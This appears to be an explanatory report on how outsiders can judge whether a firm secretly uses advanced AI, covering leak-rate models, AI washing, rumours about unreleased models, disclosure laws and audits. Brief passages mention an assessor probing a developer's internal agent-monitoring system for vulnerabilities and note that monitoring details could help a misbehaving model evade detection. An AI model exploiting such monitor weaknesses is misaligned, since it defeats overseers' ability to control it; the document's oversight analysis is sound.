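Public records contain almost nothing about how well a firm is managed, so outsiders have to rely on the usual size of management's effects. They can reasonably reject good management as the sole explanation for a doubling within a year, but not for a gain of 15%. They can exclude hardly any ordinary causes for a private trading house, which may publish neither accounts nor staff numbers.

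Public data usually cannot rule out skilled use of public AI. When that is the only alternative explanation left, the forecaster has to rely on how common each explanation is among firms in general. If ten firms use public models exceptionally well for every one that uses undisclosed advanced AI, and both kinds of firm are equally likely to produce the observed signals, the probability of undisclosed advanced use is one in eleven.

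## Allowing for concealment, exaggeration and rumour

Outsiders can mistake the effects of good management or luck for those of AI, but a firm can also mislead them deliberately. It can hide its AI use by offering another explanation for its results, or attract investors by claiming to have AI it doesn't. Rumours add further errors.

### What Flyorov read in the journals

In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin, urging him to find out whether a uranium bomb was feasible. Flyorov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. He had noticed that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany no longer mentioned nuclear fission, and inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, calls the inference correct. Britain had decided the previous summer to make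 a bomb, and the American effort was under way.

The silence was a strong signal because fission was new and exciting, and physicists would normally have kept writing about it. But it could not show how far anyone had got, or whether they meant to build a weapon. Germany's journals were just as silent, yet Germany decided not to go ahead with a bomb, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing other war work. A foreigner who applied Flyorov's reasoning to the Soviet Union in early 1942 would have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist. Inferring a determined bomb programme from silence was therefore right for two of the four countries.

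Moscow already had better evidence from a spy, who in October 1941 had passed on a secret British report that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and could be ready within a few years. According to Holloway, nobody acted on it because the German army was advancing on Moscow, and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, thought the information seemed too good and suspected a trap.

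Invented figures can illustrate Beria's suspicion. If a stolen official document had a 60% chance of reaching him when the programme was real, and a 30% chance of reaching him as a British deception when it was not, the likelihood ratio was two, so even this evidence only doubled the odds that the programme was real. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, but it is unclear how much Flyorov's letter contributed.

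Someone who notices that a firm's researchers have stopped publishing on a subject can check what they are doing now. If their professional profiles show that they have moved to product work, as the Soviet physicists moved to war work, the silence has an innocent explanation. If they have stayed in the same team and the firm is recruiting more people like them, the subject has probably become more important to the firm, though not necessarily because of AI.

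### Cover explanations in wartime

During the same war, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading many of the enemy's encrypted messages. If the Allies had attacked every ship the messages mentioned, the enemy might have realised that its codes were broken. In the Mediterranean, the Allies therefore often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a supply convoy before attacking it. The crews saw the aircraft, which gave their commanders an ordinary explanation for the attack. The German navy investigated its losses more than once, but kept trusting its Enigma cipher machines and blamed causes such as radar, spies and radio direction-finding.

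These explanations were convincing because they were partly true. Aircraft did find convoys, and radar did help to sink submarines. For any single attack, a German officer who knew about the aircraft was right to think it less likely that the codes had been broken, which is ordinary explaining away.

The *rate* of attacks was harder to explain. Suppose that patrols would normally find three convoys in ten, and that the enemy intercepts eight out of ten. If the interceptions are independent, eight or more would happen by chance only about once in 630 runs of ten convoys. An officer who examined each loss separately would find an aircraft that could explain it, and would not notice that the overall rate was improbably high.

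A firm may have a plausible reason for each of its successes, such as a gifted team for one and a new data centre for another. An outsider should also estimate how many successes those causes would normally produce together, and compare that with the actual number.

A plausible public reason for a burst of output is weak evidence either way, because innocent firms usually have one too. Suppose that 95% of firms without undisclosed advanced AI use can give such a reason, as can 90% of firms with it. Hearing one would then lower the probability of undisclosed use only from 30% to 29%. Nor should a reason raise suspicion just because it is convenient. It becomes informative when an outsider can test it. For example, if the firm credits a data centre that opened in June, research that sped up in March needs another explanation.

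### How long a secret lasts

The more people know a secret, the sooner one of them is likely to reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula for the probability *L* that a secret comes out within *t* years:

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the probability that any one of them gives it away in a year, deliberately or by accident. The formula assumes that people leak independently, that *p* stays the same from year to year, and that a single leak exposes the whole secret. It ignores the chance that an outsider discovers the secret without a leak.

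Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Yearly leak probability per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

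The highest rate is about 60 times the lowest, so predictions for a firm vary enormously.

| People who know | Exposed within 1 year, lowest rate | Within 5 years, lowest rate | Within 1 year, highest rate | Within 5 years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 51% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 6% |

If a developer has 5,000 staff and all of them use a secret model, the chance of exposure within a year could therefore be from 2% to 51%. If only 50 people know, the secret will probably last for years at either rate.

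#### Errors in the formula

The original paper also applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die, and found that the probability of exposure eventually fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* by nmrqip (2016), compared this result to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced φt with the sum of φ over the whole period, which leaves the results for groups of constant size unchanged.

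The correction matters for fast-growing AI firms. Anthropic grew from about 1,960 to 5,300 employees in the year to September 2026. If everyone there had known a secret all year, the original formula would use the final headcount and give a 2.1% chance of exposure at the lowest rate. The corrected formula, assuming steady exponential growth, gives 1.4%.

Because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if a million people know. The result also depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead of years. Doing the same for 5,000 people at the highest rate raises the chance of exposure within a year from 51% to about 70%. The weekly figure is better because it comes closer to treating leaks as possible at any moment.

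#### Objections to the leak rates

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes a more basic objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Grimes estimated leak rates using only secrets that had come out, and nobody can count the ones that haven't. This would make the estimates too high. Bletchley Park is a counterexample. Roughly 9,000 people worked there near the end of the war, and the British public learned little about the codebreaking until 1974. The chance of a secret lasting that long among so many people would be less than one in a billion at Grimes's highest leak rate and about one in three at the lowest.

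Even that secret had leaked, though not to the public. John Cairncross, the spy who had given Moscow the British bomb report, later worked at Bletchley Park and passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. A rival can therefore learn a secret long before the public does.

Hagen's other main objection, which points in the opposite direction, is that Grimes made the leak rate per person too low by counting an agency's whole staff as knowing the secret. If only 1,000 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the rate would be 30 times as high. A firm where 5,000 people knew a secret would then have a 37% chance of exposure within a year, instead of 2%. Grimes acknowledges that the staff numbers are probably too high, and chose them so that the estimate would favour conspirators' ability to keep a secret.

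Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They had discovered other people's wrongdoing, so their cases don't measure how often participants talk. Hagen partly disagrees, because all three worked inside the institutions concerned. The distinction matters less at an AI company, since an engineer who uses an unreleased model knows about it without having chosen to keep it secret.

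#### The leak record of AI companies

AI companies seem to leak much more than Grimes's cases. OpenAI had about 500 employees in September 2023, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. That autumn, the press reported on two of its unreleased projects, Gobi and Q*. Even if those were the only leaks that year, the annual rate would be 0.4% per employee, about 16 times Grimes's highest. Mythos became public by accident after about a month of internal use, and more than two dozen people later talked to Axios about unreleased models.

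The difference makes sense because AI researchers often change employers and reporters compete for news about their work. Someone who tells a journalist a model's name may lose their job, whereas Edward Snowden risked decades in prison for exposing PRISM. The AI leaks are also much smaller than the ones Grimes studied. An outsider who learns that a model called Gobi exists still knows little about what it can do, and even less about how much of the firm's research it does.

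Applying OpenAI's 2023 leak rate to a larger company would be rash, because a large company can limit each project to a smaller share of its staff. At a company with 5,000 employees, the rate would predict 20 such leaks a year.

At a large developer, the absence of rumours is still evidence against secret AI use. Suppose that 80% of frontier developers whose staff widely use a far better secret model would be the subject of a rumour about it within a year, and that 40% of developers without such use would be the subject of a false one. A year without rumours would then lower a 50% probability of secret use to 25%, while a rumour would raise it only to 67%. For a trading house where 20 people know the secret, the absence of rumours is almost no evidence either way.

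A secret may not need to last a year. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed even if people find out about it later. At Grimes's highest rate, counted in weeks, 5,000 people have about a 74% chance of keeping a secret for three months. That may be long enough for a developer to use a model to build its successor.

### AI washing towards investors

Other firms exaggerate their use of AI. They may blame job cuts on it, or overstate its role in their products to attract money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what firms tell investors, announced its first cases of the second kind in March 2024. The investment adviser Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in a machine-learning system that picked investments, and the SEC found that it had not. Another adviser, Global Predictions, had called itself the first regulated AI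 financial adviser. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that its system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help. For a time, the system had also used speech recognition owned by another company. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and its weak finances.

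The following month, the SEC set up a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose work includes fraud involving AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically, when overseas contract workers were completing them by hand. Prosecutors also alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that Saniger had told employees the rate was a trade secret.

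Hidden human labour can therefore also explain output that looks automated. An outsider who saw Nate's app completing purchases would have learned nothing about its AI without knowing how many people were helping to complete them. Payments to contractors, or job advertisements for unexplained "operations" staff abroad, are possible signs of such labour and worth looking for.

Secrecy can also hide the fact that a firm has exaggerated its AI use. A firm that refuses to reveal its automation rate may be hiding a very high or very low rate, so the refusal alone is little help in telling which.

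### Cheap and costly signals

A claim to have powerful AI is informative only if firms that lack it are less likely to make it. A firm without the AI will be tempted to claim it whenever:

expected gain from the claim > probability of being caught × cost of being caught

If Delphia had expected a one in ten chance of paying its $225,000 penalty, the expected cost would have been $22,500. A claim that brought in more than that in fees would have been profitable, leaving aside reputational damage. A start-up trying to raise millions risks even less by making vague boasts about AI, because nobody can prove them false, so such boasts are almost no evidence that it uses advanced AI.

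Economists call an action a costly signal when it is expensive to fake. To be evidence of secret AI, the action must also be harder for a firm pretending to have it than for a firm that has it. A billion-dollar chip order doesn't meet this condition, because a rich firm can afford it just as easily with or without secret AI. Solving a problem that a sceptic has chosen, under the sceptic's supervision, takes a capable firm an afternoon and may be impossible for a pretender. If 40% of capable firms would agree to such a test and pass it, compared with 2% of pretenders, passing has a likelihood ratio of 20.

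When a firm's filings and its marketing disagree, the filings usually deserve more weight, because legal liability makes false statements in them riskier. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that Presto's filings mentioned off-site workers who helped with more than 70% of orders. Liability does not guarantee accuracy, however, since the SEC found false claims in Delphia's regulatory filings as well as in its advertising.

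A denial such as "We have nothing much better than what we sell" is easy to make whether or not it is true. It is more credible when it harms the company, for example by disappointing investors who are hoping for a breakthrough. But the same denial may reassure a regulator, so the company may still benefit from making it.

### "AGI has been achieved internally"

On 18 September 2023, an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples posted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has been achieved internally". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Readers took the post to refer to OpenAI. Some gave it a little credence because, as The Algorithmic Bridge recounts, the account had previously predicted GPT-4's release date and had mentioned Gobi months before the press did. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the sentence in a Reddit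 comment, then edited it to say he was joking.

The account's record was some evidence that its owner knew people at OpenAI. But a source who is reliable about release dates can still be useless about AGI. Many employees might know and mention a release date, whereas calling a system "AGI" is a judgement, and people disagree about what the word means. Altman's comment added almost no evidence, because he might have made the same joke whether the rumour was true or absurd.

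Later events are strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI had AGI in 2023. Three years afterwards, the company's agents still needed human help on more than half of the longer tasks they completed. It is still unclear whether Jimmy Apples had heard an exaggerated account of a real advance or made the claim up.

### Q*

The next rumour was about why OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and it spread even though he returned within days. On 22 November, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery. Reuters had not seen the letter. Its report connected the warning with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Many readers inferred that the board had removed Altman because OpenAI had made an alarming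 breakthrough towards AGI.

The rumour was partly right, and it revealed a real line of research about ten months before the public could use the result. Altman soon called the report an "unfortunate leak", which came close to confirming that the project existed. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. In September, the company released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which the press identified as the product of Strawberry. OpenAI said its new reasoning model solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

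The supposed link to Altman's dismissal was much less well supported. The Verge soon reported that a source denied the board had ever received such a letter. In May 2024, Helen Toner, a former board member, said the board had lost trust in Altman because he had repeatedly withheld information from it. That is an ordinary reason to dismiss a chief executive, so the dismissal is much weaker evidence of a frightening discovery than it had seemed.

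Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the letter existed, what it said, or how capable Q* was in November 2023. Solving school mathematics would have been a modest achievement by itself, but it might have excited researchers if the method improved steadily with more computing power, as o1's method later did.

### Mira Murati's statement

In June 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, made a claim in the other direction, telling Fortune that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of those the public could use for free. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* inferred that a major improvement was unlikely soon. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the statement as confirmation that progress had plateaued, and accused OpenAI of bluffing about what was coming. Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott,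 meanwhile kept promising large advances.

Murati's statement deserved more weight than theirs in one respect, because it went against OpenAI's interest in exciting investors. But she made it while describing how OpenAI involved the public in developing AI, and a small gap between its internal and free models supported that account. OpenAI had also improved the free model just the month before, by giving free users access to GPT-4o.

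OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. Murati may still have been right, since the reasoning model may have been unfinished in June, or no better than GPT-4o at most everyday tasks, and "not that far" has no precise meaning. But the inference readers drew from her remark was clearly wrong. Even if the gap between internal and public models was small in June, that would have been little evidence of how fast the next model would improve. OpenAI had recently begun training a new frontier model, and a model that has just begun training does not yet add to the gap.

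Outsiders still don't know how capable the reasoning model was on the day Murati spoke. To judge her statement, they would need the date of each internal version and its scores on the same tests as GPT-4o.

### The missing Opus and the hidden GPT-5

In January 2025, Alberto Romero proposed in *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* (The Algorithmic Bridge) that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use because it was worth more there than on the market. He called this "pure speculation" and said he had no leaks to support it. His argument is useful here because he reasoned from indirect signals, as a forecaster would.

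He began with Claude 3.5 Opus, which had not appeared when expected. Anthropic sold its models in three sizes, of which Opus was the largest and Sonnet the middle one. In October 2024, when people expected the new Opus, the company released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. On 11 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to have a 3.5 Opus, but gave no date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. In December, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed instead that the model had performed well and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data and to help judge Sonnet's answers during training.

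Romero combined these accounts, suggesting that an expensive model might be unprofitable to sell but valuable for training a cheaper one. OpenAI, with about 300 million weekly users, had even more reason than Anthropic to keep its costs down. He also cited an estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), compared with a reported figure of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If OpenAI's models were improving while getting smaller, perhaps the company was using a hidden large model to train them.

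Each signal had another explanation. Erdil warned that his estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and developers can improve a small model by training it on more data. The argument also needed three uncertain claims to be true together: that Anthropic withheld Opus mainly for its internal value, that OpenAI had finished a comparable model, and that OpenAI withheld its model for the same reason. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true and the claims were independent, the chance that all three were true was about 34%.

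In an essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek later that January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". His denial weakens the rumour but may not settle the matter, because he dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the original version from June 2024. SemiAnalysis had been explaining the improved version from October. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

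OpenAI's releases also fit the theory badly. In February 2025, the company released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. This may well have been the large model Romero suspected existed. Although it was very expensive to use, OpenAI put it on sale within two months of his article instead of reserving it for internal use. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after the company had announced that it would combine its main line of models with its reasoning models. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have had a finished GPT-5 in January, though it probably had early versions of its components.

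OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5 to help train smaller models before releasing it, and Anthropic may have used 3.5 Opus in the same way for the October version of Sonnet. Neither company has published the training records that would settle these two narrower claims.

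## Checking the inference against direct evidence

An outsider who has allowed for luck, good management, rumour and deception may still put the chance of undisclosed advanced AI use at 30% or 60%. They need more direct evidence to get much closer to certainty. The table ranks five sources of evidence by how far each can resolve the question for someone outside both the firm and the government.

| Source | What it can show | How late it comes | Who controls it |
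|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors with internal access | How capable the unreleased models are and how much work they do | Weeks or months after the period in question | The firm, which grants access and may redact the findings |
| The firm's own risk reports and system cards | That an unreleased model exists, and roughly what staff use it for | With a release, or every few months | The firm |
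| Staff who speak out | That a model exists, or that the firm's public account is wrong | At any time, or never | The employee, who may lose their job |
| Reports required by law | How the firm assesses the risks of its internal use | Every three months, or within days of an incident | The firm writes them, and officials keep them confidential |
| Observation of data centres | How much computing power a site could hold | Often before the chips start work | Mostly outsiders |

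A regulator would rank the legally required reports higher, because regulators get to read them.

### Assessors with access to internal data

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes the result as the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment. METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026).

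METR's two-month figure is a good starting estimate of the gap between a frontier developer's internal and public models. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, two months of progress is 2.5 points, so a forecaster should want further evidence before concluding that the gap is much larger. But the figure covers February and March 2026, before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for months, and one company's gap may be far from the average.

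Assessors can also find problems the company missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The firm still decides which assessors get access and how much the public learns. METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research acceleration was heavily redacted. Before relying on such an assessment, an outsider should check whether the assessors used the unreleased models or only read documents about them, and whether they were free to contradict the firm. METR evidently was free to do so, since it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

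An embedded evaluator works inside the company continuously, which could shorten the delay from months to days. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Both pledges are voluntary. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may know the answer for months but be unable to share it. Their silence would therefore mean little, but a public statement that the company has no model far beyond its released ones would be strong evidence.

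### The firm's own reports

A system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks, can reveal a good deal about internal deployment. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour period of testing for dangerous behaviour. It also disclosed that staff reported being about four times as productive on average, but this figure is less useful than the other two facts because staff are poor judges of their own productivity.

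System cards usually appear with a release and mostly describe the released model. Charnock and colleagues point out that other internal work, such as research that does not feed into that model, may go unreported. They would prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. Companies can also report on models they have no plans to release, as Anthropic did when it disclosed Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report.

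### Staff who speak out

Insiders can reveal a secret model long before any report does, but the law protects few of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, as Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

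An engineer who uses a secret model every day may therefore have no protection under this law. If 4,000 people at a company know about the model and 100 of them have safety jobs that the law covers, it protects one in 40 of the people who could reveal the model. The law's protections also apply to reports of danger or lawbreaking, so they may not help someone who reveals only that AI does far more of the research than the company has admitted.

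SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation, but the company receives the reports. New York's equivalent law has no whistleblower provisions. Kwon and Casper observe that even a protected insider has to recognise a problem, understand why it matters to regulators and accept the risk to their career.

When insiders do talk, outsiders should give most weight to specific facts, such as the month a team first got access to a model. Outsiders can check a date against other employees' accounts and the model's eventual system card, which they can't do with a vague claim like "far more powerful."

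### What the laws require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that its additional duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover a bank or trading house that only uses other companies' models, however heavily it relies on them.

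New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties, and a code of practice describes how developers who sign it can meet them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
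|---|---|---|---|
| When the main duties apply | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Regular reporting on internal use | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months | The same | Detailed report on a model once it is on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
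| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

Under both state laws, large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including risk from internal use. The public can learn the company's procedures from it, but not which models its staff are using. The developer must also publish a transparency report before it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't require one.

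The summaries on internal use are confidential, so investors and forecasters cannot read them, though officials may share them with other parts of government. Even a regulator would learn mainly about catastrophic risk from them. If a model doubled the speed of a company's research, the summary might not include any figure for the speed-up.

### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these laws and in a proposed US federal law. The first is uncertainty about which internal uses count. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer might therefore claim that it is still testing a model that much of its research already depends on. The federal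 proposal would penalise only the release of a model outside the developer's custody, so its rules would be unenforceable against purely internal use.

Internal models also change faster than companies report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February while giving it new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to meet the company's criteria for a new disclosure. A company can also introduce and retire whole models between reports. Anthropic, for example, finished training three between July and October 2026.

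Regulators still receive summaries instead of test results, and neither state law gives them an independent way to check those summaries. To demand information from a company, they must first know that the law covers it, which depends on facts only the company has, such as how much computing power it used to train its largest model. New York partly solves this by making large developers register and renew every two years. Registration began in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. The register will list the companies the law covers, but not the models they run.

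Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before testing a drug.

AI law has moved in that direction since their paper. Illinois passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). California has passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). He also asked experts to consider requiring frontier companies to host a verification organisation on site.

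The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November and are not yet law. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that they include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also treat SB 53 as a first step and argue that California needs stronger evaluators and fuller incident reports.

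### Does the AI Act cover purely internal models?

Nobody has settled whether the AI Act applies to a model that only its developer uses. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions it needs to do things. It covers systems that a company "puts into service", including for its own use in the EU. But it covers general-purpose models only once the company places them "on the market", so unreleased models seem to be excluded.

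Pistillo argues that the Act still covers most of them, for a different reason. A model can do little research by itself, so the developer builds it into a system with access to code and computing power. The developer puts that system into service when staff start using it. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a model built into its developer's own system counts as being on the market once that system is put into service. Kwon and Casper accept this reasoning.

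Developers could cite Recital 97, which exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A frontier developer would struggle to qualify if the model helps to build the products it sells. A firm that trained its own model and traded only its own money might have a better case, since it has no customers.

The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this narrowly by comparing it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research to develop a product. On this reading, a model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's next product would not. Another exemption, for testing before a system goes into service, would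 end once staff started using the system for real work.

Where the system and its output are used may matter more than any of these exemptions. The Act can apply to a foreign developer whose staff use the system in Europe, or who sends its output to staff there. If only staff in California use the system and its output stays with them, the Act may not apply. There is therefore a fairly strong but untested case that the Act covers a frontier developer with European researchers.

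Regulators learn more about an internal model if it counts as being on the market. In that case, a developer that has signed the code must give the AI Office a detailed report, including how it has used the model to build or evaluate other models and how it intends to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. Otherwise, regulators mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

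### What researchers want firms to disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosures that would let outsiders learn much more. The list covers released models that staff use for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's infrastructure, because a model can be important inside a company even if customers also have it.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | Use in judging undisclosed AI use |
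|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and their share of the computing spent on internal AI use | Shows the size of the internal-public gap and how much staff rely on the better models |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and whether they work alone for minutes, hours or days | Shows how much of the research AI does |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models and tests its safeguards | Indirect, since heavy safeguards suggest a capable model |
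| Governance | Who has access, and which uses the company prohibits | Shows which teams should have sped up |

The paper prioritises four disclosures to limit the burden on companies. Two bear directly on undisclosed use: how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The other two concern safety measures and the behaviour the company watches for.

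Outsiders can already use public sources to estimate two of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, researcher headcount and the division of compute. They would need the company's help to get another, a list of what its AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run. This list would be good evidence of how far the company trusts its AI, although staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

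Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures would reveal automation only after it has happened. The measures could also miss the most important change, because if AI already did everything in a research project except choose its direction, automating that last step might speed up research enormously while barely changing the measured share of automated work.

### Secrecy, security and privacy

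Companies have reasonable objections to publishing this information. Rivals could use figures on a developer's compute use to learn about a new model months before its release. They might also see the developer move chips to internal research and do the same, which could encourage a race. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish rounded or delayed figures and give the details to regulators or to assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements.

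Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. This would help someone studying the industry more than someone studying one firm. If five developers used 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 45% of their compute for internal AI agents, the published average would be 20%, which would hide the developer an outsider would most want to know about. Publishing the average would not fully protect the companies either, because the first developer could use its own figure to work out that its four rivals average 22.5%.

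Security is a good reason to withhold some facts but not others. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI could help a hacker or a misbehaving model avoid detection. Assessors can examine those details privately, and an outsider judging undisclosed use does not need them. Disclosing that a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one would give an attacker very little help.

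Some measures would intrude on employees' privacy. Software that records how researchers spend their time has to monitor their screens, and publishing salaries could embarrass people. Reporting averages and medians across all researchers would avoid identifying most individuals.

Confidential reports can still be false. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company writes, but think the company has little incentive to mislead, because the report creates a record that others can later use against it. Chan and colleagues are less confident, since a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They propose that independent organisations check the figures or collect them with a standard method. This worry is serious for undisclosed use, because the firms with the most to hide have the strongest reason to understate it.

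### What a data centre reveals

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a firm might have. Satellite images show the size of a data centre's halls, its outdoor cooling equipment and its electrical substation. Building permits and applications for grid connections or backup generators may give the data centre's power in megawatts.

An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with 140 megawatts could therefore run about 100,000 of these chips. If it holds newer chips that need twice the power, it could run only about 50,000, though each does more work. The estimate is a maximum, because a half-empty hall can look the same from above as a full one.

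None of this shows who is using the chips or for what purpose. A chip performs the same kind of calculation and draws about the same power whether it is used to answer a customer's question or to run an internal research agent. The building's owner may also rent chips to several companies.

Detailed records of power use would help a little, because they might distinguish training from running finished models. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while customer demand tends to follow the working day. But outsiders seldom have such records, and a company can fill quiet hours with research. Even with the records, outsiders could not tell whether a company was running a model for customers or for staff, and that distinction matters more here.

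Subtracting customer use from total capacity does not help much either. Suppose an outsider estimates from power capacity that a firm has 100,000 chips, and from its revenue that 30,000 of them serve customers. That leaves 70,000 for everything else. If each estimate has a standard error of 20% and the errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder is about 21,000 chips. Even if the outsider knew exactly how many chips the firm used for training, they could not reliably detect 15,000 chips running secret research agents, because that number is smaller than the standard error.

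Observation is better at ruling things out than at confirming them. If a trading house has no large data centre and shows no sign of renting one, it probably has not trained a frontier model.

### Questions to put to a firm

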